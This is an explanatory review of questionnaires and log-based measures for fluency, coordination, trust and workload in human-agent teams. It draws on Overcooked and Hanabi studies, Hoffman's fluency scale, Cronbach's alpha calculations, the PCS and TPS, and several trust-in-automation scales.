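# Measuring fluency and coordination in human-agent teams: questionnaires and objective measures

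## What fluency and coordination mean in a team of people and agents

A human-agent team is a group in which people and robots, or people and software agents, work towards a shared goal. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020), one human and one machine are enough to form a team. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, sets stricter criteria. The agent must perceive, reason and act for itself, and people and agents must divide responsibilities and keep adjusting to each other as they work. These criteria exclude a person who merely uses an AI-supported tool, but can include a factory worker who assembles a product with a robot arm or a player who shares a video-game kitchen with a computer-controlled cook.

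Researchers evaluate human-agent teams with subjective and objective measures. Subjective measures are the human members' ratings of their partner and of the teamwork, usually collected in a questionnaire. Researchers compute objective measures, such as points won or seconds spent waiting, from game logs, video or sensor data. Damacharla and colleagues surveyed the metrics in use and found no agreed set for comparing human-machine teams.

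A cooking game shows why the choice of measure matters. Two players have to fill pots with onions and serve the soup. One can do all the work while the other stands idle, or one can put onions on a counter for the other to pick up and cook. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that both ways can earn much the same score. The study paired trained agents with copies of themselves and counted how often one partner supplied something that the other then used towards a finished soup. In the same kitchen, the COLE and HSP agent pairs both scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 of these exchanges and the HSP pair 1.82. These games had no human players. The problem is worse when a person plays, because they can make up for an idle agent, and the team then scores well even though the agent is a poor teammate.

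### Score, coordination and fluency

The team score is the whole team's result on the task, such as meals served, carts built or points won. Coordination is how teammates fit their actions to each other where one's work depends on the other's. Fluency is how well their actions fit together in time. A cook who leaves onions on the counter for a partner to collect is coordinating with that partner. The pair is also fluent if the partner arrives just as the onions land, but not very fluent if the partner arrives ten seconds late. Two cooks who each run their own pot and never wait for anything may score well with hardly any coordination.

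Fluency became a research topic in human-robot collaboration largely through Guy Hoffman. In the MIT thesis *Ensemble* (2007), Hoffman criticized robots for working with people in a stop-and-go fashion, one command and one response at a time, whereas rehearsed human partners time their actions precisely and often without talking. Hoffman called this quality fluency "for lack of a better term" and described it as "ethereal yet manifest", which gives little basis for measurement. A 2019 paper, quoted in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), describes it more specifically as a "well-synchronized meshing of their actions", with precise timing and plans that change with the situation.

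The thesis also contains the first evidence that fluency and efficiency might be separate. Hoffman had 32 people build ten carts each in a simulated factory, where the person brought the parts and the robot joined them with tools. One version of the robot fetched a tool only once the parts on the bench called for it. The other learned the person's habits and moved early. On a seven-point scale, people who worked with the anticipating robot agreed more strongly that it contributed to the fluency of the interaction. Yet average building time did not differ significantly. Among the 27 people whose times Hoffman could use, it was about 41 seconds per cart with the anticipating robot and 47 with the other. Hoffman suggested that a sense of fluency is distinct from the time a task takes.

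That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the anticipating teams were about 13 per cent faster on average, and with 13 or 14 people in a group a difference of that size can easily miss statistical significance. Their best times were significantly better. Hoffman also thought that ten carts gave the robot too little time to learn. The study does show that ratings can distinguish two robots more clearly than average speed does. No accepted measure of fluency existed, even for all-human teams, so Hoffman proposed several timing measures, including the share of time a person spends waiting.

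### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the later evidence comes from two games. The first is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small grid, and each can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, and both receive 20 points. The standard game lasts 400 steps.

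The kitchen's layout determines how much the players need each other. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither player can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, each player can carry onions the long way round, but passing them across the counter is quicker. Carroll and colleagues used the score as "a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that good coordination earns a higher score in their kitchens.

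Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), and a more recent benchmark for agents that play with people, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), keeps the same rules. The players try to lay down five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so that each player sees all hands except their own. On a turn a player does one of three things:

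- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight shared tokens;
- discards a card, which wins a token back;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

In the card game Hanabi, a perfect game scores 25, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to state the colour and number of every card it needs, so players have to infer each other's intentions. If a teammate points to a single red card when other hints were available, the card is likely playable now. Agents trained only with each other can develop private codes instead. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would be unlikely to guess. Hanabi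 tests coordination but involves very little fluency, because players take turns and cannot act at the same time.

### How a typical study runs

In most recent studies, a participant learns the controls, plays with several agents in random order and fills in a questionnaire after each one, while the software records the play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) fully describes one such study, in which 119 people recruited through online platforms played a harder version of Overcooked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kitchens, where they played three four-minute games, one with the researchers' new agent and one with each of two agents used for comparison. After each game, participants rated workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction on seven-point scales. The researchers also slowed the agents down,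 because people manage only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten.

In a within-subjects design, every person plays with every agent. This removes differences between people from the comparison, since a generous rater is generous to all the agents. But people improve, or get bored, from one game to the next. Researchers therefore shuffle or counterbalance the order, so that each agent comes early and late about equally often. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 with a between-subjects design, in which each of 60 users played with a single agent.

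The details vary more than the plan, and some of them affect what a researcher can compare afterwards:

- In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played one short game with six different agents and rated five statements after each.
- In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), participants did not know which agent they had. The software logged movements and collisions, and players rated one statement per game.
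- In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), some teams had two people and one agent. Participants played three kitchens with a partner before answering, so one set of answers covers three games that the scores describe separately.
- In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people went through practice and trial rounds before the games that counted.

Ratings and logs from one experiment do not necessarily describe the same group, because data cleaning can remove different people from each. In the 119-person study, the researchers dropped the games of inactive players and, separately, the answers of people who failed trap questions, which catch participants who are not reading. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, the comparison of scores included about 86 people and the comparison of fluency ratings about 64.

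### Constructs, scales, reliability and validity

Psychologists call trust and fluency constructs, meaning qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from people's answers or behaviour. Researchers usually measure a construct with Likert items, which are statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is a set of related items combined into one score, typically by averaging. The single statement in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, that the AI partner and the player coordinated well as a team, is an item. The five fluency statements in the 119-person study, one of them about feeling synchronised with the teammate, can form a scale. Not every list of items is a scale. The five statements in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* ask whether the agent adapted, was consistent,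 seemed human-like, got in the way and was frustrating, and an average of those ratings would be hard to interpret.

Reliability is how consistent a measure is across items, occasions or raters. For a scale, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha. With k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is 0 if people's answers to the items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It is 1 if each person gives the same answer to every item. A single item has no alpha, so its consistency is unknown unless researchers ask it again. Objective measures also need to be reliable, so two people who time the same video by hand should get nearly the same number of idle seconds.

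A measure is valid if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a measure is valid.

Content validity concerns whether a questionnaire's items cover the construct as defined. Hoffman defines fluency in terms of timing and the meshing of actions, but the eight published items include statements that the robot was unintelligent or untrustworthy. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires for human-robot interaction against a checklist, concluded that the items do not capture the construct as defined.

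Two measures of the same construct should agree, which is called convergent validity. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023). They filmed a person and a robot working at a shared table, varied the timing between videos, and had online viewers rate the videos on Hoffman's items. If timing and ratings both measure fluency, the ratings should change with the timing, but most did not. However, the viewers only watched, and someone who has to wait for the robot may notice more.

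Discriminant validity means that a measure does not simply duplicate a measure of something else. In Hoffman's factory study, the two robots received different ratings for fluency but similar ones for trust, as one would expect if the two questions measure different things. This evidence is weak because both groups' trust ratings averaged between 6 and 7 out of 7, which left little room for them to differ.

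A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something that happens later. For example, a trust questionnaire would have predictive validity if ratings after a practice round predicted how often people later left a pot to the agent without checking.

Measures computed from logs need to pass the same tests, however precise they are. Riedelbauch, Höllerich and Henrich note in *Benchmarking Teamwork of Humans and Cobots* (2023) that a human and a robot can both be busy throughout without a sensible division of labour, for instance because the robot is slow. Validity can also change with the setting. When Biswas and colleagues paired people with agents, the score correlated strongly with useful exchanges between partners in the Forced Coordination kitchen (r = 0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19), so it is a fair stand-in for cooperation only in the first. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues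 argue in *Position* (2026) for evaluating AI together with people, and add that researchers need to know what a log-derived signal measures before they train an agent to maximise it.

### When ratings and logs disagree

A participant may rate a partner as fluent even though the log shows long waits. The rating may be inaccurate because the person answered only one vague item after the game, perhaps in a good mood from a high score. The log measure may be misleading if it counts a welcome rest as wasted time. Weiss and colleagues report that Hoffman gave this explanation for an earlier finding that observers saw more fluency in teams whose human was idle for longer. The rating and the log measure may also both be accurate, since the work can feel fluent to the participant despite long waits.

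If the log and the rating disagree, either one of them is wrong or they measure different things, and whoever has to improve the agent needs to know which. If the log is right and the rating wrong, the agent needs better timing whatever people say about it. If the two measure different things, better timing may not change people's opinion of the agent.

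## Questionnaires on fluency, coordination and satisfaction

Most questionnaires on fluency in human-agent teams borrow from one that Hoffman developed for people who work with robots. Researchers usually pick some of its statements, adapt the wording to their task, add their own statements and group everything under new headings. Two studies can then report "coordination" scores that measure different things, so anyone who compares scores needs to read the statements behind them.

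### Hoffman's questionnaire

Hoffman sorted the statements into six subscales, each a group of items with its own score. The wording varies a little between studies, but typical items are:

- fluency: the human-robot team worked fluently together; the robot contributed to the fluency of the interaction;
- the robot's relative contribution: the robot contributed equally to the team's performance; I had to carry the weight to make the team better;
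- trust: I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time;
- teammate traits: the robot was intelligent; the robot was committed to the task;
- improvement: the team's fluency improved over time;
- working alliance, an idea from research on therapists and their clients: the robot perceived accurately what my goals were; I am confident in the robot's ability to help me.

Only the fluency subscale covers fluency in Hoffman's sense, the precise meshing of actions, and even there participants have to decide for themselves what "fluently" means, so someone who takes it to mean "quickly" is rating speed. The other subscales cover the robot's merits and the participant's relationship with it, which may depend little on timing, since a robot can be intelligent and committed but consistently late.

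The HRI Scale Database lists a shorter final version with eight items. Two mention fluency, three describe the robot as unintelligent, untrustworthy or uncooperative, and three concern how important or committed the team members were. The wording suits onlookers as well as team members, because the items use "the human" where other versions use "I".

The database's reviewers found that this version met six of 13 criteria, a rating of 46 per cent. Hoffman defined the construct, had at least ten respondents for each item in the first draft, printed both the draft and the final items, and reported a reliability coefficient and a test of validity. Hoffman did not explain where the items came from or the reasons for removing some of them, and did not run a factor analysis, which estimates how many separate qualities lie behind a set of answers from which answers rise and fall together. Without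 one, there is no evidence that the statements divide into the groups under which researchers report them. The rating mostly reflects what Hoffman published, and a poorly documented questionnaire may still work.

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) used the subscales side by side, which gives some idea of how separate they are. The study analysed answers from 196 people who had each completed 45 short on-screen rounds with three virtual robots. One robot kept to its original plan whenever it could, one replanned each time the person reached a goal, and one anticipated the person's next goal. At the end, participants rated every robot on 11 statements adapted from Hoffman's, which the researchers regrouped under fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness. "Capability" combined the robot's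 intelligence with confidence in its help, which belong to separate subscales in Hoffman's version, and "perceptiveness" was a new name for the statements about goals.

Participants preferred the anticipating robot on all five scores, by about the same margin on each. A statistical test found no significant differences between the patterns on the five scores (p = 0.93). A robot that anticipates people may be better in all five respects, or participants may have formed one overall opinion of each robot and based all five scores on it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it had no robot that was, for instance, well timed but unreliable.

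### From answers to a score

To score a subscale, researchers first turn each answer into a number, usually from 1 for "strongly disagree" up to 5, 6 or 7 for "strongly agree". They reverse the scores for items where agreement indicates a worse rating. On a seven-point scale, the reversed score is 8 minus the answer, so a 2 becomes a 6. Then they average the items for each person and each agent, as Liu and colleagues did, and compare the averages between agents.

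Suppose a participant gives the robot a 6 for contributing equally, a 5 for making an important contribution, and a 2 for the statement "I had to carry the weight". The last item is reverse-scored, so the 2 becomes a 6 and the contribution score is (6 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.67. Without the reversal, the score would be 4.33, which understates how highly the participant rated the robot's contribution.

Reversed items also partly protect against participants who agree with everything. A participant who ticks 7 for all three of those statements scores 5, because the 7 on the reversed item becomes a 1. Without reversed items, the same participant would score 7.

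The number of points on the scale matters when comparing studies. An average of 4 is the middle of a seven-point scale but three quarters of the way up a five-point one. Subtracting 1 from the average and dividing by the number of points minus 1 converts both to a score from 0 to 1. The converted scores may still not be comparable, because people may use a five-point scale differently from a seven-point one.

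Before averaging, researchers should check that the items belong together, and most use Cronbach's alpha for this. Alpha compares the sum of the item variances with the variance of the total score, and variance measures how far people's answers spread. Take three fluency items, each with a variance of 1.5, so that the item variances sum to 4.5. Suppose the total scores have a variance of 9, because people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. With three items, k / (k − 1) is 3 / 2, so

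α = 3 / 2 × (1 − 4.5 / 9) = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Researchers commonly call values of 0.7 or higher acceptable, 0.8 or higher good and 0.9 or higher excellent. In this example, the average correlation between pairs of items is 0.5.

Alpha is useful for catching scoring mistakes. If each pair of the three items correlates at 0.5 when scored correctly, forgetting to reverse-score one item lowers alpha to −0.75. A negative alpha nearly always means that an item is scored in the wrong direction.

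A high alpha is much weaker evidence that a scale measures one thing. One reason is that alpha rises with the number of items. Items that correlate at 0.5 give 0.75 if there are three of them and 0.93 if there are fourteen, although the items are no more closely related. The other reason is that separate groups of items can produce a respectable alpha between them. Imagine a six-item scale with three items on timing and three on trust, each with a variance of 1. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.8, and timing has no relation at all to trust. The item variances sum to 6 and the total has a variance of 15.6, so

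α = 6 / 5 × (1 − 6 / 15.6) = 0.74.

This alpha is almost the same as for the three fluency items, but the average mixes two unrelated qualities. An agent with good timing that nobody trusts could get the same score as a trusted agent with poor timing. Factor analysis would reveal the two groups of items in such data, so the lack of one for Hoffman's questionnaire matters more than the size of any alpha.

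### Surveys in two Overcooked studies

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the 119-person study that introduced an agent named TALENTS, participants filled in a five-part survey after each game. The fluency part has five statements:

- the team worked fluently together;
- the collaboration contributed to the fluency and better performance of the interaction;
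- the team's fluency improved over time;
- the interaction felt natural and effortless;
- you felt synchronized with your teammate's actions.

The last of these is the closest to Hoffman's definition because it is about timing. The statement about the collaboration is the weakest. Hoffman's version is about the robot's contribution to fluency. The new version is about the contribution of the collaboration, which is hardly distinguishable from the interaction it is supposed to improve. It also adds performance, so a participant who found the game smooth but low-scoring has no good way to answer. A good agent can score low on the statement about improvement, since a pair that works well from the start has little room to improve over four minutes.

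All five statements are positive, so only the trap questions elsewhere in the survey protect the fluency score against people who agree with everything. The researchers report significance tests for the fluency and trust scores but no alpha.

The "coordination" part of the survey has a more serious problem: three of its statements concern how much each partner did, not how the partners fitted their actions to each other. These are that the teammate contributed equally to the team's performance, that "I had to carry the weight to make the team better", and that "I was the most important member of the team". They closely match Hoffman's subscale on the robot's relative contribution.

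In Overcooked, two cooks with a pot each contribute equally but may hardly coordinate. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, both have to contribute, even if one spends half the game waiting for the other. A player who makes most of the decisions while the agent reliably supplies ingredients may feel like the most important member of a well-coordinated team. A low score on this part may well reflect a fair complaint about an idle partner, but it is not evidence of poor coordination.

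The satisfaction part has four statements: "I enjoyed the gameplay experience", "I felt frustrated at times during the collaboration", "The task was engaging and immersive", and "I felt satisfied with the overall team performance". Researchers have to reverse the score for frustration. Enjoyment and immersion depend largely on the game, which was the same for every agent. If a better agent raised only one of the four answers, by two points, the satisfaction score would rise by half a point. Players may also base their answer about team performance on the number of points they earned, so some agreement between satisfaction and the team score is built into the questionnaire, and is poor evidence that people like an agent for the way it works with them.

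Frustration also appears in the workload part, which uses items from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Participants rate how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. If an agent keeps blocking a corridor, the annoyance can worsen both the workload and satisfaction scores. Improvements on both are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

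*Beyond Partner Diversity*, a 2026 study of an agent named IBTS, avoids one of these problems in its questionnaire. The researchers adapted the fluency items from Hoffman and built on the TALENTS survey for trust and satisfaction, including the four satisfaction statements above. They kept the statements about carrying the weight and being the most important member, but they report scores for fluency, trust, satisfaction and "work balance". "Work balance" suits those statements much better than "coordination". The printed questionnaire does not mark which statements count towards which score, so another team could not be sure of calculating work balance in the same way.

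Two other statements come closer to coordination: that team members help one another deal with problems, and that the participant frequently had to change their own actions to take account of a teammate. The second is hard to score. Adjusting to a partner is part of good coordination, but "had to" and "frequently" suggest a nuisance, so a high rating could be praise or a complaint.

Some of the IBTS teams had two people and one agent. Participants in these teams rated their human and AI teammates separately on statements about fluent work, trustworthiness and commitment. The ratings of human teammates are a useful reference point for the agents' ratings, which were lower on trust. Other statements cover the whole team. One of them, about feeling synchronized with "your teammate's actions", is ambiguous for someone with two teammates. A participant who kept colliding with the other person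 might give a low rating for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The table below lists where the same few statements, with small differences in wording, ended up in three questionnaires.

| Statement | Hoffman | Liu and colleagues | *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team worked fluently together | Fluency | Fluency | Fluency |
| I had to carry the weight to make the team better | Relative contribution | Contribution | Coordination |
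| I am confident in the teammate's abilities | Working alliance | Capability | Trust |
| The teammate was committed to the task | Teammate traits | Not included | Trust |
| The team's fluency improved over time | Improvement | Not included | Fluency |

### The Perceived Cooperativity and Teaming Perception Scales

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two more recent questionnaires, supported by much fuller evidence. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based the items on theories of cooperation.

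People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) to rate their partner's behaviour in one stretch of joint work. The scale draws on joint activity theory, which holds that people who work together need shared knowledge and must be able to predict each other and influence each other's actions. Earlier researchers had turned this theory into eight characteristics of a good agent, such as making its intentions visible, being dependable and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues rewrote each characteristic as one or more everyday statements beginning "I had the feeling that". For visible intentions, the statements are that the agent could communicate its status and that it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The first draft had 15 items.

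The Teaming Perception Scale (TPS) measures the sense of being a team. Its nine items form three subscales: Team ("The agent and I were a team"), Self ("I supported the agent") and Partner ("The agent supported me"). Answers to both questionnaires run from 1 to 6, with no neutral midpoint. Both also have a version for human partners, in which "the person" replaces "the agent". The researchers wrote the items in German, had bilingual speakers translate them into English, and had another translate the English back as a check. They found seven slight mismatches and corrected the English.

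They then tried the questionnaires on 409 people in three settings:

| Task | Participants | Partner | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, the cooperative card game | 94 students | A person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, in turn | PCS and TPS |
| Fact-checking encyclopaedia articles | 182 people from an online panel | Four versions of a chatbot, in turn | PCS and TPS |
| Planning long car journeys | 133 electric-car drivers | Tesla's trip planner | PCS only |

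The researchers left the TPS out of the driving study because a route planner has too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

The PCS performed well on the usual statistical checks. In the Hanabi data, a factor analysis found a single factor, which accounted for 47 to 55 per cent of the variation in the answers, depending on the partner. One item said that the agent was able to realize that the two partners had different approaches to the goal. The researchers dropped it because answers to it were only weakly related to the rest and participants were unusually unsure how to answer it. The remaining 14 items had an average alpha of 0.93. As calculated above, 14 items reach that value with an average correlation of only about 0.5, so the factor analysis is the better evidence that the scale measures one thing. The one-factor model fitted most samples tolerably, but it fitted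 badly for the chatbot that added sources to its corrections without being asked, which weakens that evidence.

It is less clear that the PCS measures something new. Attig and colleagues gave participants other established questionnaires in the same session and predicted which would be most closely related to the PCS. The average correlations were 0.74 with the partner's perceived competence, 0.68 with how transparent and predictable the system seemed, 0.66 with its trustworthiness, 0.57 with warmth and 0.53 with usefulness. The order broadly matched their predictions, but all five correlations are strong. With human partners, the correlation with competence was 0.84, so people who rated their partner as better at Hanabi also tended strongly to rate the partner as more cooperative. The researchers note that answering many questionnaires in a row can inflate correlations, and they suggest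 spreading the questionnaires over time.

The two new scales also overlap, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 between the PCS and the Team subscale of the TPS. A study that uses both will therefore rank partners similarly on each, even though the PCS is meant for a single episode and the TPS for a relationship that builds up over several. None of the three studies followed a partnership long enough to test that distinction.

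The TPS also illustrates that items can have a high alpha without measuring a single factor. Its nine items had an average alpha of 0.88, which most researchers would accept as grounds for averaging them, but a three-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model in all seven samples. Attig and colleagues advise reporting the three subscales separately, but allow an overall score if its alpha is at least 0.80. All seven samples met that threshold, so the rule would have allowed an overall score that hid the differences between the subscales.

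Those differences are large in Hanabi. The table gives average ratings out of 6.

| Subscale | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| All nine items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Participants rated their own efforts about equally highly with every partner, even those they thought were poor. Including the Self items narrows the gap between the human partner and the learned agent from about two points to 1.2. The Self subscale was also unreliable in this game, with alphas between 0.37 and 0.50, probably in part because the item "I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent" makes little sense in Hanabi, where both players have the same goal from the start. Reliability was better in the chatbot study, where people could choose how much effort to put in. Attig and colleagues recommend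 a small pilot in which participants also say how confident they are in each answer, to find items that do not suit the task.

An item on the PCS such as "it was predictable how the agent would react" records a participant's impression, but in some tasks researchers can test whether participants can predict what the agent will do. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 48 people watch a recording of a person and an agent playing the building game Minecraft. They stopped the recording every two minutes to ask multiple-choice questions, some of them about what the agent would do next. People did better on the questions about the agent's reasoning and future actions when the screen also displayed an explanation of its decisions. These questions have right answers, so a confident but mistaken participant cannot score well. However,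 stopping to ask them would disrupt the teamwork under study. Paleja and colleagues therefore tested understanding in one experiment and teamwork in another, so they could not compare the same person's understanding and sense of fluency.

### Human and machine partners

The human and agent versions of the PCS and TPS have the same wording apart from the partner's name, so researchers can compare an agent directly with a person. In the Hanabi study, each participant played two games with each partner and then filled in both questionnaires. The rule-based agent followed strategies taken from human play. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one, and earlier research had found that agents trained with a single partner often play badly with other partners.

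On the PCS, the average ratings were 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. The rule-based agent scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the human, a small but statistically significant difference (d = −0.23). The two did not differ significantly on the TPS as a whole. The learned agent scored more than one standard deviation below both the human and the rule-based agent on each questionnaire.

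These questionnaires therefore distinguish good partners from bad ones much more sharply than humans from machines. This is desirable in a measure of cooperation, since an agent that cooperates as well as a person should get a similar score. However, the test was fairly easy because the learned agent was a poor partner for most people. A questionnaire can detect that without being able to rank two competent agents, which is what researchers usually want it to do.

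The small advantage of the human partner on the PCS is also hard to interpret. Participants did not know during the games whether they were playing with a person, but the researchers told them before the questionnaires, so some of the difference may come from what people believe about machines. The wording would have revealed this anyway, because the items refer to "the person" or "the agent". A neutral term such as "my partner" would let participants rate a teammate without knowing what it was.

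Attig and colleagues did not compare the ratings with game scores, errors or timing, and name such comparisons as a next step. A high PCS score is good evidence that people found a partner cooperative, but without these comparisons it is uncertain how far this depends on how the partner actually played.

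## Questionnaires on trust and workload

Hoffman's questionnaire and the TALENTS survey include a few statements about trust. Other questionnaires measure only trust, and most of them come from research on automation, such as driver assistance, rather than on teams. That field usually defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the agent's advice or leaving a job to it. Trust and reliance can differ, because people sometimes have to depend on an agent they distrust.

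### The 12-item Trust in Automation scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"):

- Statements 1 to 5 are negative: the system is deceptive; it behaves in an underhanded manner; I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs; I am wary of it; its actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome.
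- Statements 6 to 12 are positive: I am confident in the system; it provides security; it has integrity; it is dependable; it is reliable; I can trust it; I am familiar with it.

Some researchers reverse the first five answers and average all 12 into a single trust score. Others compute two averages, one for distrust (statements 1 to 5, not reversed) and one for trust (statements 6 to 12). Jian and colleagues favoured a single score because trust and distrust were almost exact opposites in their data, with correlations of about −0.95.

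Later evidence favours scoring trust and distrust separately. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one of the two behave well and the other behave badly. The bad chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, a strong relationship but well short of exact opposites. A statistical model with one underlying attitude fitted the answers badly, and a model that separated trust from distrust fitted better, though still not well on every measure of fit.

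The wording may explain part of this result. People sometimes skim or misread negative statements, which can make those statements group together even if they measure the same attitude as the positive ones. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but still advise against a single score, because it hides differences that matter. For example, a newcomer to a cooking game who has hardly any opinion of the agent might average 1.4 on distrust and 2 on trust. An experienced player who knows that the agent delivers onions reliably but keeps blocking the corridor might average 5.6 on distrust and 5 on trust. Both players would get a single score of 3.9.

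Some of the statements also suit games poorly, since few players would call a computer-controlled cook deceptive or harmful. If a player gives 1 to all five negative statements and 3 to all seven positive ones, the overall score after reversing the negative ratings is (5 × 7 + 7 × 3) / 12 = 4.7. This is above the midpoint of 4, although the player rated every positive statement below it.

### The three-item short form

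Twelve statements are too many if researchers want to ask about trust after every round. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore extracted a short version, the S-TIAS. They first had 540 people read a description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, and fill in the full scale. They then looked for the statements that were most closely related to the total score and to people's stated intention to use the system. Three did best across the applications:

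- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

Participants answer from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

The researchers tested the short form in two more experiments, with 182 and 180 people. Participants read about a trustworthy or untrustworthy virtual assistant and rated it on either the full scale or the short one. The first experiment varied the assistant's performance, and the second varied its integrity, meaning how fairly it treated the user. The table gives the average ratings and the difference between them in standard deviations (d).

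| What varied | Scale | Less trustworthy assistant | More trustworthy assistant | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form therefore responds to a change in trustworthiness at least as strongly as the full scale. One likely reason is that some statements in the full scale have less to do with trust. "I am familiar with the system" correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with an unreliable system.

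None of the three S-TIAS statements mentions fairness, yet the score dropped sharply for the unfair assistant. The questionnaire seems to measure an overall judgement of the system, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score whether people found the agent incompetent or unfair. Its alpha of 0.97 fits this reading, since with only three items it implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, which means the items measured nearly the same thing.

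The validation also has gaps. Participants read about an assistant but never used one, and the trustworthy and untrustworthy versions differed far more than two competent game agents would. The short form was designed for repeated use, but each participant filled it in only once. The S-TIAS predicted people's intentions well, and adding it to a model that already included the assistant's trustworthiness raised the explained variation in intentions by 23 percentage points in one experiment and 37 in the other. But the intention questions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and someone who has just agreed that they can trust the assistant is likely to agree with that too. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

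McGrath and colleagues also found separate trust and distrust factors in the full scale. They still kept the single score, arguing that its high alpha shows that the statements measure a similar construct. This argument is weak because a scale with separate factors can also have a high alpha, as the TPS data showed. Researchers who want a single score are better off with the short form, whose statements are all positive.

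### Körber's questionnaire and the Trust Perception Scale-HRI

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire separates trust from the beliefs that lead to it. Its 19 statements, rated from 1 to 5, form six subscales:

- reliability and competence;
- how understandable and predictable the system is;
- familiarity with similar systems;
- the intentions of the developers;
- the person's general propensity to trust automation;
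- trust in this particular system.

Researchers reverse the scores for negatively worded statements and average each subscale. The subscale for trust itself has only two statements, roughly that the person trusts the system and can rely on it.

The subscales help explain a low score. If players find an agent competent but unpredictable, its developers know to work on its predictability. The propensity subscale describes the participant, so researchers can ask those questions once, before the first game. Propensity scores are most useful in a between-subjects design, where a group that happens to contain more trusting people will rate its agent more highly. The questions about developers may puzzle participants who know nothing about them.

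Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI measures people's trust in robots. Participants estimate the percentage of the time that the robot will, for example, act consistently, follow directions, provide feedback or malfunction. The full scale has 40 items, and a 14-item version suits repeated use. Researchers reverse the items about errors, malfunctions and unresponsiveness, then average the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Estimating a percentage is more concrete than rating how dependable the robot is, but the score mixes performance with communication. A robot that makes mistakes but reports them clearly can score higher on the communication items and lower on the others.

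### Home-made trust questions

Many researchers write their own trust questions instead. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Nine articles (26.5 per cent) used custom questions, seven (20.6 per cent) used a validated scale, and eight combined several measures. The nine articles with custom questions accounted for about half of the experiments in the review. Ten of the 34 articles did not define trust, so readers cannot check whether the questions match what the researchers meant by trust.

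A broader 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, cited by McGrath and colleagues, counted 30 scales for trust in technology. Researchers still most often used custom measures, many of which had only one question.

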